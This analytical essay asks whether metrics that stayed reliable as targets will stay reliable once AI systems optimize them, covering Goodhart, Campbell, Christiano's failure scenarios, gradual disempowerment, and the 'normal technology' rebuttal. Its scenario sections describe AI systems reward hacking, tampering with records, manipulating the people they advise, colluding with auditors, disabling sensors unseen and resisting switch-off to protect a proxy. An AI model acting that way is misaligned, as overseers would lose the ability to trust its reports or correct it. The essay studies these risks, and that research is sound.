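# Do the conditions that kept past metrics reliable still hold when AI systems optimize the proxy?

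## Why some metrics stayed reliable after they became targets

Institutions use metrics to track things they cannot measure directly. A central bank follows a price index and a school follows exam results, and the people responsible for those numbers have reasons to make them look good. Economists and social scientists have warned since the 1970s that a metric tends to become less reliable once people target it, and AI developers face the same problem when they train a system to raise a score. Some metrics have still stayed reliable through decades of this pressure. Whether they give us reason for optimism about AI depends on why they stayed reliable.

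In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) imagines a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, and who then bases part of the grade on how many questions each student asks. Students would probably respond by asking many questions that get in the way of learning. The number of questions is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that people pursue in place of something they value but find harder to measure. Learning is the *true goal*, which is whatever the people who set the proxy want it to stand for. The students are *optimizers*, meaning whoever or whatever acts to raise the proxy. Officials, firms, training processes and AI agents can also be optimizers. *Optimization pressure* is how hard and how widely an optimizer searches for ways to raise the proxy, and here it grows with the share of the grade at stake. The *measurer* is the person, body or system that produces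 the reading, in this case whoever counts the questions.

A student who asks ten pointless questions is *gaming* the proxy, raising it without a matching gain in the true goal. *Tampering* is gaming that alters the measurement itself or influences the people who report it, as when a student adds strokes to the tally sheet or pressures the classmate who keeps it. The teacher can stop pointless questions by grading something closer to learning, but a better proxy doesn't help while students can rewrite the record.

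### What Goodhart and Campbell wrote

In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each bank tended to pick the monetary aggregate (one definition of the money stock) that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The British economist Charles Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018), a blog's copy of what appears to be his own encyclopedia entry, that the breakdown looked worst for the aggregates the banks had chosen. The oil shock and a property bust could explain some of the breakdown, but they don't obviously explain why it looked worst for those aggregates.

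Goodhart said at a conference in Sydney in July 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers the following year, credits his "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience" with the first reference to the law. Goodhart calls it a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

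The American psychologist Donald Campbell came to a similar view from studying social programmes. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), a version of which he presented in 1974, he wrote that "the more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making ...". He added that the indicator becomes more apt "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Goodhart described a forecast that stops working, whereas Campbell argued that the pressure also damages what is being measured.

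Goodhart and Campbell described what tends to happen to measures under pressure, and neither claimed that every measure fails. Campbell limited his laws to "at least" the United States and admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. The absolute version came in 1997, when the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The writer Dan Davies argues in *trying to do something you probably shouldn't* that this version cannot be right. He points out that Goodhart advised on New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989, which began modern inflation targeting, so Goodhart can hardly have opposed targets as such.

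Several metrics support Davies. Homicide counts have stayed more reliable than most crime figures because a killing usually leaves a body and a death record that the police do not control. Household surveys ask mothers about the children they have lost, so a health ministry cannot improve the resulting child death rate by editing its clinics' returns. Consumer price inflation, which Davies calls a controversial and inaccurate measure, still tracks prices after more than three decades as a target. One reader of his post replied that the link between two per cent inflation and a good economy may be weakening. That is a fair reply, because a metric can remain accurate as a measure of one thing while it fails as a proxy for another.

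Campbell thought the census and the cost-of-living index were "relatively immune to distortion" and urged researchers to study the institutions behind them. But he also noted that people in Chicago trusted the census more than the vote, although elaborate precautions protected the vote and few protected the census. He explained that jobs, money and power had always depended on votes, while until recently hardly anyone had used census figures for political decisions. If people had little reason to distort a metric, its past reliability is weak evidence that it would stay reliable once they did.

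### Why the cost of gaming matters

Goodhart later helped show, in a formal model, that the collapse is sometimes reversible. In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) consider a statistician who fits a scoring formula to honest past data, publishes it, and applies it to people who now know how it works. Suppose the formula multiplies some characteristic by a positive weight β. A person who overstates the characteristic by *a* raises their score by β*a*. In the simplest case, overstating costs the person (*c*/2)*a*², so each further bit of exaggeration costs more than the last. The person does best by choosing *a* = β/*c*, which raises the score by β²/*c*.

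Since *c* is the same for everyone, exaggeration raises every score by the same amount, β²/*c*. The statistician can subtract that amount and recover the predictions that honest data would have given. People still exaggerate, because anyone who stopped would be scored too low, and Hennessy and Goodhart count the wasted effort as a loss to society.

The repair works only if the statistician knows *c*, the cost of exaggeration. If a new tool cuts that cost to a tenth of what the statistician assumed, scores are inflated by ten times the correction. Differences between people can also prevent the statistician from eliminating the bias, as in related work by Frankel and Kartik that Hennessy and Goodhart cite. So a published formula can remain accurate under gaming if the cost of gaming is known and fairly uniform. The model also assumes that the statistician starts with clean records and that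 nobody tampers with the outcome data, and in practice somebody has to ensure both conditions.

### The five conditions

An outcome is *hard to fake* when the easiest way to change the number is to bring about what it measures. When faking is easier, people do whatever changes the number. Campbell's example is the clearance rate, the share of crimes that police solve. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick found that a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, and he believed that many of those confessions were false. False confessions raised the clearance rate without solving any crimes.

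Davies goes further and argues that a direct measure of an outcome cannot be gamed at all. For example, a vaccination programme that aims to cut smallpox cases does not make the number of cases a worse measure of smallpox. A reader answered that officials see only the cases that someone detects and reports, and that they can lower the count by testing less or by frightening the people who report. Davies gives a good argument that direct measures resist ordinary gaming, but it does not show that they resist tampering.

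*Independent measurers* protect against that. A measurer is independent when it gains nothing from a favourable reading and the optimizer cannot instruct, pay or punish it. The same reader noted that central banks are responsible for inflation and that it would be a mistake to let them compile the price index. Without independence, the record itself becomes unreliable. Campbell describes police who failed to write down complaints, or waited until they had solved the crime, and who were hard to catch because no separate record of the complaints existed. In a school experiment in Texarkana, contractors' pay depended on pupils' gains in test scores, and an outside evaluator found that the contractors had been teaching the answers to items on the final test.

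A separate office is not always independent. Manheim warns that managers whose own standing depends on the results may leak the details of a secret metric. Goodhart observes that authorities who have set a target often overlook manipulation so they can claim success.

Even when measured honestly and accurately, a single metric captures only part of what people want. *Plural overlapping indicators* prevent an optimizer from sacrificing everything that one metric leaves out. Campbell draws on studies of Soviet industry in which factories judged by weight made the heaviest nails they could, while factories judged by the number of items made the smallest. Overlap is important because two indicators that measure the same goal in different ways should move together, so a gap between them suggests a problem. Extra indicators also help when nobody is cheating. Height correlates with skill at basketball,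 but the tallest players are rarely the best, so Manheim suggests scoring height together with athleticism, practised skill and experience.

Using multiple indicators protects against gaming only to the extent that the indicators differ. In another of Manheim's examples, tests in six subjects are no safer than tests in two if students can cheat on all of them in the same way. Campbell expected multiple indicators to ease the problem, but noted that V. F. Ridgway, an earlier critic of performance measures, doubted it.

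*Slow optimizers* help keep a metric reliable, though the literature on metrics mostly implies this rather than stating it. Davies recommends redundant measures that managers regularly retire and update, and Manheim recommends scheduled reviews because metrics go astray as behaviour changes. Such advice assumes that the review comes before the damage is done. People usually need time to find a loophole, more time to teach it to others, and some nerve to use it, and meanwhile whoever maintains the metric can repair it. Without that delay, a loophole spreads to everyone before the next review, and a wider search finds loopholes that no clerk or student would have found. Slowness alone is weak protection, since the monetary targets of the 1970s had only human optimizers and still lost their meaning within a few years.

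The last condition is *human judgment able to overrule the number*. It is needed for gaming that follows the letter of the rule, because the rule can't catch it. The Texarkana contractors answered their critics by saying that the agreed goal was a higher score on one test, and that they had delivered it. Most people thought this scandalous, which was possible only because they had an idea of education apart from the test. In Vietnam, the American military adopted the "body count" because it was more conservative and easier to verify than earlier estimates of enemy casualties. Field commanders then came under pressure to score well, and having bodies to count became a goal in itself, which Campbell partly blamed for the massacre at My Lai. Making the count harder to fake would not have helped, since the bodies were real, so someone had to be willing to say that a high count was a bad result.

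Relying on judgment also has drawbacks. People try to win favour with whoever is judging them, and Manheim adds that rules decided after the event can look unfair and invite corruption. As a compromise, Davies suggests letting a metric trigger an investigation without tying large rewards or penalties directly to it.

The five conditions combine points that these writers make separately, so the list should not be attributed to any one of them. Manheim comes closest, with advice on who can alter the data, diversified measures, human judgment and limiting the pressure to maximize, but his list is longer and organized differently. The conditions also overlap. For example, a household survey of child deaths depends both on outcomes that are hard to fake and on interviewers who do not work for the clinics.

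### Why the question matters for AI

Much AI training optimizes a proxy by design. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains that judging whether an answer is helpful or accurate takes careful human checking, which is impractical to repeat at every step of training. Developers therefore train a *reward model* to predict human ratings, then use its score to train the AI system. OpenAI warns against optimizing such a proxy too much. Doing so can lead to *reward hacking*, in which an AI system scores well on its training or test signal in a way its designers did not intend.

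Some accounts of AI risk extend this problem from training to society at large. For example, the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes a scenario in which people gradually lose control to systems that are good at raising whatever people can measure. People who doubt such accounts cite metrics that stayed reliable as targets. They argue that if officials with careers at stake could not make homicide counts meaningless, then optimizing a metric does not always make it diverge from what people want. Others reply that circumstances protected those metrics, and that AI may remove those circumstances.

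Pessimists argue that AI weakens these conditions, because a fast system can search for loopholes, produce convincing fakes and influence the people doing the measuring. Others expect ordinary correction to keep working, since people notice when a metric has gone bad and have good reason to replace it. A more practical view is that the conditions have always taken effort to create, and that institutions can deliberately build them around AI systems, as some already have around officials and firms.

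## The case that AI weakens these conditions

The pessimistic case begins with institutions' existing fault of pursuing what they can count. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) argued that machine learning will make people much better at getting "what we can measure" and that this could lead to a slow catastrophe. He was describing what he expected if researchers fail to solve *intent alignment*, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what the people using them want. He didn't discuss the five conditions themselves, but his argument gives a reason to doubt each of them.

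### How the proxies come apart

Suppose someone wants Bob to vote for Alice. They can try many ways of persuading him, see which ones work, and do more of those. Christiano argues that this trial and error can't help Bob work out whether voting for Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because that requires understanding why an action leads to good results. He draws the same contrast between reducing reported crimes and preventing crime, and between having wealth on paper and having real control over resources.

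Measurable goals are already easier to pursue than goals that are hard to measure. Christiano argues that machine learning widens this gap because it lets people try a huge number of strategies and keep whatever raises the score. It may help with hard-to-measure goals too, but his argument only requires that it help less. Being able to search so easily could also defeat Hennessy and Goodhart's correction for exaggeration, which requires knowing how hard it is to game the metric.

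In Christiano's law enforcement example, the police start by reducing complaints and raising the public's reported sense of security. Eventually, he predicts, these numbers improve because the system creates a false sense of security, hides information about its failures, suppresses complaints, and coerces and manipulates citizens. False reassurance is gaming, while hiding failures and suppressing complaints is tampering because it cuts off the reports that the numbers come from. Having two indicators doesn't help much because both depend on what citizens know and are willing to say. Christiano doesn't discuss a homicide count taken from death records, which would be harder to corrupt, so his example is persuasive about weak proxies but doesn't show what would happen to strong ones.

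"For a while we will be able to overcome these problems," Christiano writes, by recognizing them, improving the proxies and restricting particular abuses. But he expects that as the world becomes more complex, people will no longer be able to find these fixes by reasoning alone. They will need trial and error, which again requires something measurable to aim at, though perhaps over a longer period. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano gives some reasons for the complexity. AI systems think quickly, there are a great many of them, and each has seen far more data about its own domain than any person has. He adds that AI is also likely to take over the work of understanding a domain well enough to deploy AI in it.

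Most of the argument depends on this handover. If people could still judge the repairs themselves, a faster optimizer would lead to more repairs and more expense, but the metrics would stay reliable. Christiano's argument requires the stronger claim that people will lose the ability to tell a good repair from one that merely looks good.

In the last step, attempts at repair are "opposed by the collective optimization of millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals". This can happen without any conspiracy. If a system has been raising the public's reported sense of security, switching it off will lower that number, so a system that pursues the number has a reason to prevent the switch-off. People really will be getting richer for a while, and Christiano thinks most of them may never agree at any one time that something has gone wrong. Countries that slow down will fall behind economically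 and militarily. Looking prosperous is also one of the measurable goals, so the usual signs of a country in trouble may not appear.

### What happens if people add more checks

Christiano (2021), in *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, imagined a society that measures better, as a sensible one would. Its early failures are all cases of tampering or fraud. In one, an AI financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. In another, a factory colludes with its auditors and reports an excellent quarter with no revenue behind it. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as the messages coming out of the city say that all is well.

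People fix these problems fairly easily. When they discover a fraud, they heavily penalize the AI system responsible in training, so that it learns to avoid anything they might later recognize as fraud. They correct the audited figures and check on the city by satellite. They also audit the auditors and monitor the auditors' offices and email for threats. If someone corrupts the link to one camera, a hundred others still work. This society deliberately builds independent measurers and overlapping indicators, and for a time these safeguards work.

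The conditions weaken because AI systems come to build and run the checks. As the economy speeds up, machines make and install the sensors, lay the communication lines and maintain the systems of accountability. A person who wants to know whether a factory is making widgets or weapons has to ask another AI system, which people have trained to make sure that nobody reports a problem. Disagreement between AI auditors stops being useful too, because some always report that all is well, while others, trained to be sceptical, always report a problem that they can't demonstrate in terms a person would understand. Eventually machines disable the sensors without any report showing it.

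A hundred cameras installed by the same machines may work more like one camera than a hundred, because whatever corrupts one could corrupt them all. Someone could look for this specific weakness in a real system. Christiano's story deserves much less weight as a forecast, as he acknowledges. In it, the alignment problem is harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he expects, and he put the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each. He also centred it on a transition of about three years, which feels a bit fast to him. He thought a much slower transition would be significantly less frightening because people would have time to solve the problems.

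### Why people who tampered tended to get caught

*Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) suggests several reasons why people might not take back control if the proxies fail, a point Clarke found unclear in the original essay. A police chief who gives up a biased prediction algorithm may see reported crime rise and lose the job. Companies that profit from the systems will lobby to keep them. The available numbers will all look good, so critics will have only a vague sense that something is wrong. People may also close medical and law schools once AI does the work, and then nobody will have the skills to take it back. Clarke finds these patterns in climate change, the spread of farming and the colonisation of New Zealand, but calls the comparison "far from decisive evidence". None of those cases shows a trusted metric failing.

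Clarke's comparison with human institutions is more relevant to metrics. American police departments use a system called CompStat to track crime and police activity, and its figures affect officers' pay and promotion. By Clarke's account, it made cities much safer at first but later led to widespread misreporting. Reported crime in New York fell by 80 per cent one year, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40 per cent. Clarke's only source is a podcast, and the post doesn't give the year or the baseline, so these figures are best treated as an illustration.

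Clarke sees two differences between such cases and AI. Human institutions contain "corrective mechanisms", such as political checks and balances and ordinary common sense, and AI systems pursuing a measurable goal may have neither. Outsiders can also partly work out what is going on inside human institutions, so people who tamper with a measurement tend to get caught, as Clarke says eventually happened with CompStat. AI systems are hard to interpret, so their tampering may be harder to catch.

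The CompStat case partly supports Clarke's worry about losing human safeguards. Widespread misreporting takes many officers, and some of them were willing to tell an interviewer about it. An AI system that altered the records might need no accomplices, and then nobody could confess. But the human safeguards weren't especially good, since the misreporting became widespread before anyone stopped it.

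Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, disagreed in the comments, writing that "ML systems are way more interpretable than humans," so replacing people with AI systems shouldn't make tampering much harder to catch. A commenter called Ofer took him to mean that a neural network is easier to study from the inside than a brain, and replied that this was the wrong comparison. Ofer argued that it is easier to find out why a newspaper editor put an article on the front page than why Facebook's algorithm showed someone a post, especially since one can ask the editor.

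Shah accepted that a single AI system replacing a whole institution would probably be harder to interpret than the institution. He expected AI to replace individual people first, though, and thought people could still prevent the failure during that period, but that it would probably be too late once AI systems were replacing whole institutions.

Clarke acknowledged having imagined AI replacing whole institutions, and agreed that Christiano's scenario felt closer to AI replacing individuals. But Clarke doubted that an institution would keep its structure once AI systems filled its jobs. People start at the bottom and earn trust as they learn, whereas an AI chief executive could copy itself into the intern's job. If some other structure works better, competition will favour it even if outsiders find it harder to understand. Shah agreed, and said his own case for expecting about as much interpretability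 as today was "not a particularly strong argument".

Shah and Ofer were partly asking different questions. Shah asked whether an expert can look inside the system, and Ofer asked whether anyone can get a reason for a particular decision. A metric depends on a narrower condition, that tampering leaves a trace an outside measurer can find and understand. An AI system might well leave a fuller record than a police station does, but that would help only if the measurer can obtain the record and doesn't need the same AI system to explain it.

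### Institutions that no longer need people

Christiano and Clarke mostly worry about whether people can tell that a number is wrong. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) raise a different worry, that institutions may lose their reason to care. They argue that economies and states serve people fairly well because people steer them explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because institutions depend on human labour and thought, which pushes them to keep people reasonably well off. They say the second influence is easy to overlook "because we have never seen its absence".

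Kulveit and colleagues' closest real example is the *rentier state*, which lives on income such as oil revenue and so depends less on its citizens. Such a state can use its wealth to keep the elite and the army loyal. They think AI could put many more states in this position. If AI systems produce most of the output, the state can live on taxes from AI profits. If they staff the police and the army, there are no human officers or soldiers to refuse an order. If they draft and interpret the law, officials no longer apply it with human discretion.

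Kulveit and colleagues don't apply this argument to the reliability of metrics, but it is relevant to that too. A government that depends on healthy, educated workers has its own reasons to want an accurate count of child deaths, and it loses some of those reasons if it no longer needs the workers. It also loses clerks and inspectors who might refuse to falsify the count. Even a metric that remains accurate, such as GDP, could stop meaning what it used to. Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy that thrives by traditional measures while more and more of its growth goes to computing infrastructure that serves no human purpose.

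They expect these problems to spread. For example, if the state supports people who have lost their wages, those people come to depend on the state just as it stops depending on them. David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, has argued that past bureaucracies and corporations had to keep some people "happy and healthy enough to actually run them", which gave those people some bargaining power. He has also conceded that aligning AI with its designers' intentions might be enough to prevent the outcome he fears.

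The main reply, Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), builds on that possibility. It argues that the convincing versions of the scenario either depend on misaligned AI or end with power in the hands of a few people, which is a different danger. In his view, people will lose their wages, but some will still own capital, AI systems can invest it for them, and governments can tax what AI systems earn. The leaders of a few states and companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them and strong reasons to coordinate. Because the process is gradual, people can also study the problems as they appear and use AI to help solve them.

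Kulveit replied in the comments on Davidson's post that property rights and taxes both depend on the state, so the plan relies more heavily on an institution that is itself under strain. He also doubted that formal power would remain real power, pointing out that the British tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king no longer has much say in how it is spent. Another commenter objected that English kings lost their power through rebellion and the threat of it, which looks more like an open takeover than gradual drift.

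Davidson's reply depends heavily on the truthful advisers. In Christiano's original argument, investors also have advisers, but these manipulate them into believing that their money has changed the world. Trial and error can easily produce an adviser that seems truthful, but training one to be truthful is much harder. Davidson considers a market in which people prefer flattering AI and companies stop offering the honest kind, and he found that version more convincing than he had expected. He still thinks it fairly unlikely, because AI will have to be truthful wherever people can check it, and that truthfulness might carry over to what they can't check. Researchers can test whether it does, and much of the disagreement depends on the answer.

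Jedlička (2026) makes a second criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?*, that Kulveit and colleagues include only the feedback that makes the risk worse and leave out the organized opposition that earlier technologies provoked. He is right that they say little about such opposition, beyond arguing that AI-equipped security forces could suppress unrest. Christiano expects populist pushes for reform but thinks they will be badly aimed. Jedlička similarly notes that if companies lay people off, the real cause matters less than whom the public blames. Opposition based on an inaccurate picture of a technology can still stop it, but people need an accurate picture to repair a metric.

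### What the position predicts

None of these writers set out their case as a list of tests. Applied to the five conditions, it predicts the following as AI systems become more capable and take over more of the work:

- Outcomes that people found hard to fake will become easier to fake, so scores will rise further above what a careful later check finds.
- Measurers who gain nothing from a good reading will still report too many of them, because AI systems supply their evidence or can deceive them.
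- Separate indicators will improve together while the true goal does not, because the same optimizer can influence all of them.
- AI systems will find and spread new ways of gaming a proxy faster than the people in charge of it can repair it.
- People who keep the formal right to overrule a number will use it less often, and will rely more on AI advice when they do.

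## The case that ordinary correction will still work

People who doubt these predictions often point to powerful optimization methods that institutions adopted in the past. When those methods gave absurd answers, people noticed and rejected the answers. If AI is similar, the five conditions don't have to stay intact, because people will keep repairing them.

Grue_Slinky made this argument in *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a late 2019 post on LessWrong, an online forum that discusses AI risk. The main example is the American mathematician George Dantzig, who invented the simplex algorithm in the late 1940s. The algorithm is a fast way to find the best mix of things when the goal and the limits are both weighted sums. Dantzig had access to early military computers and decided to have one plan his meals. He studied earlier work on diets, took care over the data, and told his wife to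 serve whatever the IBM 701 prescribed, starting that evening.

When Dantzig used a computer to plan his diet, the first plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next plan included 200 bouillon cubes a day. Several more attempts went no better, so he settled for a common-sense diet.

Grue_Slinky concludes from this that people generally try a new method on everything, find out where it doesn't work, and stop using it there, and that this exploration rarely does much harm. For example, people still cared about love, honour and justice after computers arrived, even though computers can't reduce them to arithmetic.

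The story also supports a narrower lesson, that people can easily overrule a proxy when its error is obvious. Dantzig never managed to repair his proxy, since each time he removed one absurd food the algorithm chose another. He was safe because he could see that the menu was ridiculous and refuse to eat it. If the menu had been plausible but lacked one vitamin, he might not have noticed for months.

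One commenter on the post made a similar point about refusal. Early algorithms gave advice that people could take or leave, so there was almost no risk in finding their limits. The systems in *What failure looks like* act on their own, and the commenter expected their mistakes to be subtler and to appear only once the systems were running in a real environment. Another commenter thought the scenario applied only when AI runs a very large share of the economy, perhaps more than 90 per cent, and said that history offers no real precedent for that. If that is right, the Dantzig example doesn't count against the scenario, but very little else that happens before AI reaches that share can count against it either.

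### What the lack of visible damage shows

Grue_Slinky also objected that deep learning was already widespread in 2019 without any particular sign of the predicted failure. A gradual failure should show up gradually, so those who predict it should be able to say how capable AI must be before anyone notices.

The commenter who had given the 90 per cent figure replied that AI still had very little effect on the economy. They counted disputes about biased algorithms as early evidence, since nobody can directly measure whether a classifier is fair. But they pictured the failure as a world in which everyone alive has a great life and people have only lost their influence over the future. About six other people interested in AI safety had rejected that picture, though they still found Christiano's scenario convincing as a world in which daily life gets worse.

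The absence of visible harm is real evidence against the scenario if it involves daily life getting worse, but hardly any evidence if it involves only people losing influence. Critics find this frustrating. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that people tell them their work will destroy the world but offer "no standard argument to respond to".

Grue_Slinky's last objection was that Christiano had no obvious reason to single out measurability. Deep learning in 2019 also needed huge datasets and was poor at working out causes, and either weakness could support an equally alarming story. Economic output, for example, is easy to measure, but a country has at most a few hundred yearly figures for it, far too few for deep learning.

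The reply was that deep learning would probably overcome its other weaknesses in time, but that getting systems to do what people mean rather than what they measure was the problem most likely to remain. This has held up on data, since language models now learn from enormous amounts of unlabelled text. The example of economic output still has some force, though, because an optimizer has few chances to learn by trial and error how to game a metric reported once a year, while it gets feedback from clicks within seconds.

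### Slow adoption, testing and the law

The most developed version of the optimistic case relies on institutions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, and they think people can stay in control of it without a technical breakthrough. Their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* summarizes the argument as a long causal chain between what AI can do and what it does to society, with a chance for people to intervene at each step. Developers have to turn a model into a product, organizations have to adopt the product, and people and laws have to adjust.

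In earlier work, Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or which children are at risk of maltreatment. Most of these systems still use simple statistical methods that are decades old. The two think safety is a major reason, because complex models are hard to test for every situation that might arise.

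Their example is a sepsis prediction tool sold by the health software company Epic. It seemed highly accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis, so in testing the tool was partly relying on conclusions doctors had already reached. The accuracy score was a proxy, and it failed when the tool's predictions were compared with whether patients actually had sepsis, an outcome that was hard to fake.

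Narayanan and Kapoor expect most failures to be discovered this way or sooner, because a system has to work reliably on less important decisions before an organization lets it make important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, it would be out of service the same day.

Narayanan and Kapoor also point to self-driving cars. Waymo reportedly has a cautious safety culture and has the best safety record, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They believe that safety helped cause Waymo's success, partly because regulators could revoke a company's licence. When fast automated trading was thought to have contributed to the stock market's "Flash Crash" of 2010, regulators added circuit breakers that halt trading. If this pattern holds, cautious organizations will limit how quickly an optimizer's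 effects arrive, however fast it computes.

Existing law gives people further ways to respond. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) argues that the common law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, already offers a framework for many of the problems AI agents raise. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) analyses who might be liable when someone delegates a task to an AI agent.

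Ordinary correction eventually worked in Arkansas, but the people harmed by the state's algorithm had to do much of the correcting. The state used the algorithm, called RUGS, to set the hours of home care that disabled people received, and cuts to those hours harmed many of them. Patients, lawyers and journalists campaigned against it, state officials resisted, and a state court struck it down. The state gave it up after about three years.

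#### Who has to adopt AI before it can game a metric

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster progress, thinks Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the wrong users. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, it argues that the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption, often without asking their institutions. It cites a survey in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year.

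Narayanan and Kapoor warned that counting users exaggerates adoption. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but using it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The AI Futures Project answers that hours of use are a poor measure of importance, since an official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in one session.

Slow adoption of AI protects institutions from metric gaming by their own AI systems much better than from gaming by outsiders who use AI. In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that someone planning a cyberattack or a bioweapon doesn't have to go through the slow process of organizational adoption. The same is true of someone who wants to game a metric from outside. A hospital may take ten years to let AI manage its waiting list, but a company that wants to flood a website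 with fake reviews can start immediately.

It also does little about what happens in training. A developer can optimize a model against a reward model for weeks before any customer adopts it. Until then, only testing can catch the resulting problems, and it sometimes misses them. The guide, from September 2025, acknowledges that the harm done by *sycophancy*, chatbots' tendency to flatter people and agree with them, took most observers by surprise.

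*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. This is close to Christiano's own position, since extra time helps only if people can still judge whether the repairs work.

The optimistic case depends on institutions that two of its advocates, Narayanan and Kapoor, think need substantial repair. Their preferred policy is resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, which requires many agencies and companies to act competently together. But they say that the United States is "not great at normal policymaking" and blame decades of accumulated veto points and procedure.

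### Whether a more capable agent takes more

Economists have written extensively about what happens when one person, the *principal*, pays another, the *agent*, to do something the principal can't fully observe. The agent can often earn *agency rents*, payments beyond the agent's cost of doing the work. The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that Christiano's scenario is basically an agency problem and doesn't fit what economists have found about such problems.

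A textbook model shows why a cleverer agent need not cost more. Suppose doing the work costs the agent *c* and produces a good result with probability *p*. If the agent doesn't do the work, the result still looks good with probability *q*. The principal sees only the result, pays a bonus *w* when it looks good, and can't impose a fine when it doesn't. The agent will do the work if *pw* − *c* is at least *qw*, so the smallest sufficient bonus is *c*/(*p* − *q*). After covering its costs, the agent then keeps *qc*/(*p* − *q*) on average, which is called the agency rent.

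In the formula, intelligence matters only if it changes *c*, *p* or *q*. If *c* is 8, *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.1, the bonus is 10 and the rent is 1. If the agent then gets better at making undone work look finished, so that *q* rises to 0.5, the bonus doubles to 20 and the rent rises to 10. If the agent also gets better at the work itself, *c* falls and the rent falls with it, but *c* would have to drop from 8 to 0.8 to bring the rent back to 1.

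AI makes real improvement easier as well as gaming, which both sides of the debate often miss. If software can match fingerprints and camera footage quickly, a detective can raise the clearance rate by solving burglaries and has less reason to seek false confessions. Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to saying this when they discuss defence. They note that Google added language models to its tools for fuzzing, which means feeding software strange inputs to expose its faults, and that AI can help people detect deception as well as practise it. An optimizer will tend to use whichever route is easier, so a forecast that considers only one is incomplete. The balance will also differ between metrics, because there are more ways to teach a child arithmetic faster than to give a country's citizens good reasons to feel secure.

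Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined Hanson's argument in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020). They concluded that findings from economics don't transfer easily to AI. Economists rarely model agents who are more intelligent than their principals, and the models they do have are brittle. Agency rents are also too narrow a measure, because the principal-agent relationship is only part of most AI risk scenarios.

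Hanson referred to models in which the principal has limited rationality and the agent is perfectly rational. A reader asked him which models he meant, then searched the five review papers Hanson had cited and found no such models. The textbook model also leaves out such a principal, because it assumes that the principal knows *q*. A principal who doesn't notice that the agent has become better at faking results will keep paying the old bonus for work that nobody is doing.

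Hanson therefore has less support than he claimed, but the literature doesn't support Christiano either. Carlier and Davidson still thought agency models were the best available way to estimate how much wealth and influence AI agents could accumulate. One commenter found this the most exciting part of their post because it suggested that people could extend the models to cover AI.

### Recommender systems as an early test

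Recommender systems, which choose the posts, films or products someone sees, are the first large test of the claim that there is no visible damage. On social media they often rank posts by *engagement*, such as clicks, likes and replies, as a proxy for what people value. These signals come from the same people the system acts on.

A commenter on Grue_Slinky's post quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who thinks the failure Christiano described has already happened here. Russell argues that an algorithm rewarded for clicks will change users to make them more predictable, and that extremists are more predictable than other people. He exaggerated when he added that the algorithm had "destroyed the EU, NATO and democracy". In the same quotation, Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied that Facebook had changed this a while ago.

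Russell claims both that engagement differs from what users want and that the algorithm changes the users. The evidence for the first claim is fairly good. In a preregistered audit, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's engagement ranking with a reverse-chronological feed. Twitter's algorithm amplified emotional posts hostile to the other political side. Users said these posts made them feel worse about that side, and they didn't prefer the political posts the algorithm chose. So whatever had changed at Facebook, at least one large platform was still ranking by engagement, and this did its users some harm.

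*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found a wider gap among young adults. Using a fixed pool of content, it compared an engagement-maximizing feed with feeds built on what participants said they wanted. It measured similarity with rank-biased overlap, which compares two ordered lists and gives most weight to the top. The feeds built on stated preferences were less similar to the engagement feed than a random ordering was, which suggests that engagement ranking pushed down some of the things people said they wanted near the top. The engagement feed also put engagement ahead of trustworthiness in its top places. Further down, the lists necessarily became more alike because they drew on the same limited pool.

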